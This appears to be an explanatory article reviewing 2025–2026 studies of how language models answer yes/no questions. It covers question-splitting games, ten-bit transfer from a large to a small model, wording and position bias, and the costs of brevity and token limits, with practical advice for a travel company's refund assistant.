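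### Finding one article among 1,024

Several yes/no answers can identify one item among many, provided each question divides the remaining candidates evenly. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. A questioner sees the opening paragraphs of $N$ Wikipedia articles, one of which is the secret target. An answerer, the same model in a separate conversation, sees only the target and replies "yes" or "no". The questioner gets exactly $\log_2 N$ questions (two for 4 articles, ten for 1,024), which is just enough if every answer supplies a full bit.

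A model can lose the game if its questions divide the candidates slightly unevenly. In one game with 16 articles, Claude Opus 5's questions reduced the candidates to 9, 5, 3 and then 2. Every answer was correct, but the model had to guess between the last two articles and chose the wrong one.

Each of six models played 68 games. The table shows how often the answer to the first question was "yes" ($p$), the entropy of that answer ($H(p)$), and how many of 1,024 candidates would typically remain after ten questions with the same yes/no split ($1024 \times 2^{-10H(p)}$).

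| Model | First answer "yes" | Bits | Candidates left | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 1.2 | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.92 | 1.7 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 1.1 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 5.2 | 28 |

Kimi and GPT were the only models that often asked about spelling, such as whether the subject's name begins with a numeral or a letter from A to G. This kind of question can split a list of articles almost exactly in half, whereas the split from "Is the subject a person?" depends on how many of the articles are about people.

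The estimate of 5.2 remaining candidates for Opus 5 is probably too high. Its later answers were "yes" 35% of the time, and applying that rate to the other nine questions leaves about 1.8 candidates. A low rate of "yes" can also come from wrong answers to well-balanced questions. Potash had three other models check the answers, and 32 of Opus 5's 40 losses contained at least one wrong answer. Only 7 losses had answers that were all correct but fit more than one article. This second problem was the more common one for the other five models, accounting for 52 of their 84 losses.

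A wrong answer does more damage than a question that splits the candidates unevenly, because it eliminates the target and the questioner cannot tell. Even a small error rate adds up over ten questions. The five leading models won 95% of their games with 4 articles and 55% with 1,024. Potash summarises the decline as a success rate of 0.928 per question, but $0.928^{10}$ is 47%. The published curve is closer to the results because it also includes a constant factor of about 1.17.

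### Ten answers from a larger model

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used yes/no answers to pass knowledge from a large model to a small one. They see this as a possible security measure, because if a powerful model can send only a few bits out of a data centre, a thief can't use its replies to smuggle out the model. The main test used Claude Opus 4.5 as the large model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small one.

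1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution.
3. Opus answers each question "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku revises its solution using the ten answers.

Only the answers count towards the ten bits. The computer running Opus can also run a copy of Haiku and regenerate the questions, provided both copies produce identical text. That isn't guaranteed even at temperature 0, as the thousand replies about Richard Feynman showed. If the copies differ, Haiku's questions can go to Opus in full, since the security limit covers only data leaving that computer.

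Rinberg and colleagues took the problems that Haiku first got wrong and Opus got right, and measured the share that Haiku solved after the exchange. This recovery rate was 23% to 72% on benchmarks they class as easier and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems.

#### The compression ratio

For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Opus's full responses averaged 195 tokens. The tokenizer used for the count has 100,277 tokens, and choosing one at random takes $\log_2 100{,}277$, or 16.61 bits. A full response therefore counts as 195 × 16.61 = 3,239 bits, and the compression ratio is

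$$\frac{10}{3239} = 0.0031$$

The denominator overstates the information in a response because real text is much more predictable than random tokens. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed chat messages to about 0.09 of their size on this scale. At that rate, the average GSM8K response would take about 290 bits, and ten bits would be 3.4% of it instead of 0.31%.

The ten answers also don't reproduce the response. On GSM8K, Haiku still got 77% of the problems wrong after receiving them.

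Ten bits would often be enough to send the final answer itself. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024 numbers. Opus could have sent the correct answer to every AIME problem it had solved in ten bits each, while the question protocol recovered 6.9% of them.

#### When Haiku answers its own questions

Revising a solution could help Haiku even if Opus's answers contained nothing useful. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so no information came from Opus. The table gives the average recovery rates over three runs.

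| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

With no bits from Opus, the headline ranges would have been 19% to 67% and 6.5% to 36%. Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with Opus's answers and 107 with its own, so about nine tenths of the recoveries didn't require Opus. The headline figures mostly measure what Haiku gains from checking its own work. The benefit of the ten bits is the difference between the last two columns, which is clear for geometry but small or negative for most of the others.

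Even some of the control's recoveries may have happened without the questions, because Haiku's answers vary between attempts. When it simply retried 39 AIME problems it had previously got right, it failed 59% of them. It would presumably also get some problems right on a second attempt that it had first got wrong.

It's also unclear whether Opus had the correct answers when it responded to the questions. Rinberg and colleagues write in their main text that the answering model received the correct answer to each problem, but in an appendix they write that it used its own solution in the main results. In a variant where the answering model definitely used its own solution, the average recovery rate was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% with Haiku. These results give no sign that Opus's answers helped, though the comparison isn't clean, because the average includes problems Opus had failed and a judge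 model could stop the questions early.

In 31% of the problems Haiku recovered, Opus answered "yes" every time. Predictable answers like these carry less than a bit each. Rinberg and colleagues note that an answer with an 80% chance of being "yes" carries $H(0.8)$, or 0.72 bits, on average.

In one published example, Haiku corrected its solution even though Opus answered one of its questions incorrectly. The problem was to add up a shopping bill with tax on some items, and the correct total is $16. Haiku asked whether $16 was correct, and Opus answered "no", the only "no" among its ten answers. Haiku's revised total was still $16, so the correction can't have come from what Opus said about the total. The researchers describe that "no" as having revealed an arithmetic error.

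Other answers did give Haiku information it lacked. In one problem, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" meant adding ten times the fourth friend's number, and a "no" corrected the misreading. In about 37% of the recoveries, one or two answers were corrections and the rest were mostly confirmations. The method fails when Haiku doesn't ask about its mistake. In programming problems, for example, it often asked about type hints and error handling when the bug was elsewhere.

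Asking 100 questions instead of ten raised the recovery rate from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K but lowered it from 37.9% to 35.6% on MBPP. Better questions helped more than additional ones. When Opus wrote the ten questions as well as answering them, the rate rose to 51.5% on MBPP and from 7.9% to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. But a computer running only Haiku can't regenerate questions that Opus wrote, so Opus would have to send those too, and the exchange would take far more than ten bits.

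## What decides whether a model says yes or no, and what brevity costs

A yes/no answer can carry nearly a full bit of information about the prompt but little about the customer's case, because the prompt also includes the wording of the question. Suppose the travel company's software asks the assistant "Should we refund this booking?" and the assistant answers "no". If it also answers "no" to "Should we refuse to refund this booking?", the first answer may have depended more on the wording than on the fare rules.

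*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates three things that a one-token yes-or-no answer combines: the verdict on the case, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that word in the printed options.

### Asking the question both ways

Let $p_+$ be the probability that the assistant favours the refund when "yes" means refund, and $p_-$ the same probability when "no" means refund. Then

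$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to "Should we refund this booking?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Should we refuse to refund this booking?" 80% of the time. Its stance $z$ is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, a slight lean towards the refund on a scale from −1 to 1. Its pull $b$ is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, half the largest possible pull towards "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the assistant usually opposes the refund, and someone who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

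An assistant with the same stance and no pull would favour the refund 55% of the time under both wordings. An assistant that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1.

The pull can come from the word "no" or from its position after "yes". To separate these, Huang asks each question with the options in both orders. With $b_1$ for the pull when "yes" comes first and $b_2$ for the pull when "no" does,

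$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

The word "yes" is still both a particular word and the affirmative verdict, so Huang runs another test with the labels A and B, independently varying the question's wording, the meaning of the labels and the printed order. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming what the question proposes verdict attachment.

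### What Huang found

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, using different reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma sets an action that does more good overall against a moral rule that forbids it. Every configuration showed at least one measurable pull on its answers. The main comparisons use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

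The two most instructive models, both with reasoning off, have opposite profiles.

| Model | Apparent bias ($b_1$) | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly every question, whether it was asked about approving or opposing the action. Almost all of this tendency came from the word "no" and its position, and the model's verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates use less data than planned because Huang's program could not parse some of the model's replies.

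Luna would pass an ordinary check that only reverses the question. But with neutral labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict more strongly than any other configuration did. The preference also appeared with other sets of labels, at strengths from 0.16 to 0.42. These figures alone don't show whether the preference is also present in yes/no questions, cancelled by an opposite pull towards the word "no", or arises mainly when the options have labels. In either case, asking both opposite questions and averaging the results cancels a pull that is equally strong in both.

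#### Close cases and clear ones

To measure each model's stance without a yes/no answer, Huang had it rate both courses of action on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the request. The difference between the ratings is the stance $\theta$, from −1 to 1. A simple curve then relates it to the yes/no answers:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the pull, and $s$ is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. If a model with $m = -0.4$ and $s = 0.3$ has no preference on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$), the two probabilities are 0.21 and 0.79, so $b$ is −0.58. If it strongly favours the action ($\theta = 0.9$), they are 0.84 and 0.99, so $b$ is only −0.15.

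A biased model can therefore look unbiased on a set of easy questions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning really was robust to the word, since its fitted pull was near zero even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small apparent bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fit suggests two strong pulls in opposite directions. If refund decisions behave like moral dilemmas, the wording should matter little for a plain Saver fare and much more for a customer who cancelled an hour after the deadline.

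#### Reasoning and free text

Reasoning reduced some influences on a model's yes-or-no answer but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three effort settings, while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A user who only reversed the question would have missed this improvement. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will produce any. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort wrote no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls.

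In another test, the models stated their decisions in their own words, with no options in the prompt, and two judge models from different families classified the replies. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and in those replies they always agreed on its direction. Across all replies, they agreed 99.3% of the time. The median correlation between the decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87 across 21 configurations.

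Models evidently have fairly stable judgments about these dilemmas, which a single yes/no question can hide. Huang concludes that the distortion comes from forcing a decision into a fixed code, not from asking for a decision. But the dilemmas are well known, and the models may have seen them in training.

### Is there a general lean towards "no"?

Three other studies report that models favour "no", but they measure different things.

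In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models legal texts and replaced neutral questions such as "Valid or void?" with "Is this clause valid?" In English, every model then gave the negative answer ("void" or "no") more often, although Braun had expected models to agree too readily, as people do in surveys. GPT-4o's share of negative answers rose from 37% to 63%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

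The published counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the English lean is towards the word "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid", but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. The table instead applies Huang's formula to the counts for the English "agree" and "disagree" questions.

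| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Pull ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Four models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o barely leans either way. The verdicts of all five moved against the statement under both wordings. Braun used only one prompt for each wording, so other prompts might give different results.

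In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models on 6,600 factual questions, such as "Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?", half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. All 12 answered "no" somewhat too often. The test doesn't separate a bias towards the word "no" from a bias against affirming statements, so either could be the cause. Larger models and those trained as assistants were usually more balanced.

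The broadest evidence for a pull towards "no" comes from *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), an October study of moral judgments by eight models in six languages. For plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language showed this pull. It averaged −0.11, which is equivalent to −0.22 on Huang's scale because the study's formula halves the difference.

Negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" reversed the pull in 19 of the 48 combinations, largely because the meaning of "yes" had changed. When models had to start a sentence with "yes" or "no", that word conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. An English "yes" usually meant "I do not agree" in reply to "Do you not agree?", but almost always meant "I do" in reply to "Don't you think...?"

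Other models lean strongly towards "yes". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will "probably" attend a party "might" attend it. They turned reasoning off where possible and computed

$$\text{bias} = \text{accuracy when "yes" is correct} - \text{accuracy when "no" is correct}$$

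Fourteen models leaned towards "no" and fifteen towards "yes", with values from −0.66 (towards "no") to +0.84 (towards "yes"). The direction changed within one family, from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.57 for the 4B version and +0.28 for the 8B version. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" almost every time and still scored 54.8% overall. Only nine models scored above 50% both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

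Some of the errors may again come from the meaning of "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% on questions starting "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 20.8% on questions that used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. If we read its "yes" to the second kind as "yes, it is correct", that score rises to 79.2%, almost the same as the first.

Models often lean towards "no" on plain questions, but a particular model may not. The measured lean combines the effects of the word itself, its position and the verdict it expresses. These effects vary by model and can cancel each other out. The lean also depends on how many questions are close calls and on what "yes" means in each of them.

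### Answering without working it out

Balanced questions don't help if the model has to answer before it can work out the answer. A model that must begin with "yes" or "no" has to reach its answer within the fixed number of layers that process the prompt. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token goes through the layers again, and the text can hold intermediate results, such as the number of days between a cancellation and the departure date.

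*PaceReasoner* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer either after reasoning or almost immediately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy after this training. The model's short replies averaged 12 tokens before the answer, probably mostly formatting.

| Benchmark | After reasoning | Almost at once |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 77.8% | 37.2% |
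| Commonsense | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 36.9% | 36.4% |

Answering immediately halved the model's accuracy in mathematics but barely lowered it on the other two benchmarks. The result on those two is less certain, because the training used the test questions and rewarded short answers that matched the majority of the long ones. The model may have learned some of the multiple-choice answers during training.

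The loss can be much greater on hard problems. In *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 3% to 10% of problems from a difficult mathematics contest when they had to answer without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash still solved 50%.

Asking for a one-word answer doesn't necessarily have this cost, because an operator can limit the final answer without limiting the reasoning trace.

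### When a brief answer beats a long one

More text isn't always better. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models 1,485 benchmark problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small and four large models then answered these problems under three conditions. The control used the ordinary prompt, the brief condition asked for a short explanation or calculation, and the third asked for only the answer.

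| Models | Control | Brief | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

For the large models, brief replies were more accurate than both unrestricted and answer-only ones. These models' median reply fell from 197 tokens in the unrestricted condition to 78 in the brief condition and 57 in the answer-only condition. An answer needs far fewer than 57 tokens, so many of the "answer-only" replies must have contained more than the answer.

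Hakim attributes the improvement to less overthinking, on the view that long replies introduce errors. But the way Hakim selected the problems would produce part of this pattern even if brevity had no effect. The large models had done badly on these problems with the ordinary prompt, and some of those failures were peculiar to that prompt, so almost any other prompt would raise their scores. The small models had done unusually well on the same problems, so a new prompt would tend to lower their scores, and their scores did fall. Testing a different prompt of ordinary length would have shown how much of the change came from brevity.

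The brief prompts also differed in format. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt gave no instructions about the reply, while the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence. The checker marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find an answer in it, so clearer formatting could raise the score without better reasoning. For the yes/no questions, the control prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap between large and small models hardly changed on those questions.

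The result therefore covers only 7.7% of the problems and doesn't show that brevity helps on the rest. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the four large models had an unusually large deficit.

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) gives independent support, because its tasks weren't selected based on earlier failures. Models had to choose software functions and fill in their arguments for 200 benchmark tasks. All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, succeeded 44% of the time with no reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens and 25% with 256. Choosing a function takes few steps, so the best length for a mathematics problem is probably greater.

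### Limits that cut reasoning short

A request for brevity lets the model plan a short reply, while a token limit can stop it in the middle of a long one. If the reasoning and answer share one limit, a long trace can leave no room for the answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, express the accuracy under a limit as

$$\text{accuracy} = F\,a_{\text{finished}} + (1-F)\,a_{\text{cut off}}$$

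where $F$ is the share of replies that finish in time, and the other two terms are the accuracies of finished and unfinished replies. With a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The program that looked for answers in the unfinished replies found a correct one in 31.8%. Overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

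With its thinking mode off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit. It still wrote an average of 152 tokens, so this compares short working with long working that often hit the limit. Easier problems tend to take fewer tokens to finish, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that a higher limit would make nearly every answer correct.

Larger models can lose more because they write longer traces. At 512 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 18.4% with thinking and 95.5% without.

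The same problem affects other models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score on basic arithmetic from 72.2% to 53.5% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 69.5% to 44.3%. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% using 379 tokens on average. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that, among six newer reasoning models, those with shorter traces tended to lose less accuracy under tight limits.

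A model can do worse with unfinished reasoning than with none. In one test by Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of contest problems without written reasoning, but 17% when a limit cut its reasoning to half the usual length. Grok 4.1 kept 80% to 90% accuracy with 30% of its usual tokens, so the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the model.

### Using yes/no answers with care

The easiest precaution is to avoid negative questions. The travel company can ask "Is this booking refundable?" instead of "Isn't this booking refundable?"

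For important decisions, the company can ask two opposite questions, each with the options in both orders. This takes four requests instead of one, and each must include the whole complaint. The software could issue a refund only if all four answers support one, and send mixed results to an employee, whose time also costs money. Measuring verdict attachment takes eight versions with neutral labels, but the company needs to do this only when it evaluates a model.

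The assistant can also state its decision in a sentence, which a second model then classifies. This requires a second model call, and some replies contain no clear decision. Such replies were rare in Huang's dilemmas, but about 15% of the free sentences that Huang and colleagues collected didn't clearly take a side.

The company should also test whether reasoning helps with its own questions before paying for it. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode caught up with its ordinary mode only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens, compared with 153 for the ordinary mode. If reasoning does help, the limit should be high enough for nearly all replies to finish, and the software should treat any reply that reaches it as missing and run it again. Giving the answer its own token allowance prevents the reasoning from using up the tokens the answer needs, but requires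 another model call when the reasoning runs over.

If the service reveals token probabilities, the company can correct a constant lean toward "yes" or "no". Bhatt and Ivanova average the log probabilities of each word over about 100 labelled questions, half with each correct answer, and subtract these averages from later scores. On one set of reading questions, this raised the raw Llama 3.1 8B model's score from 59.0% to 87.9%. The main drawback is that new settings usually need new labels, because the correction seldom transfers. It kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt and 22% of transfers to another dataset.

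Even without probabilities, the company can use labelled examples to measure accuracy separately for cases where "yes" is correct and cases where "no" is. If nine in ten customers were on the Saver rate, an assistant that refused every refund could score 90% overall while getting every flexible booking wrong.

None of these steps removes the influence of a friend's remark that the booking is refundable, because every version of the prompt includes the remark. Testing for that influence by deleting the remark would double the number of requests.
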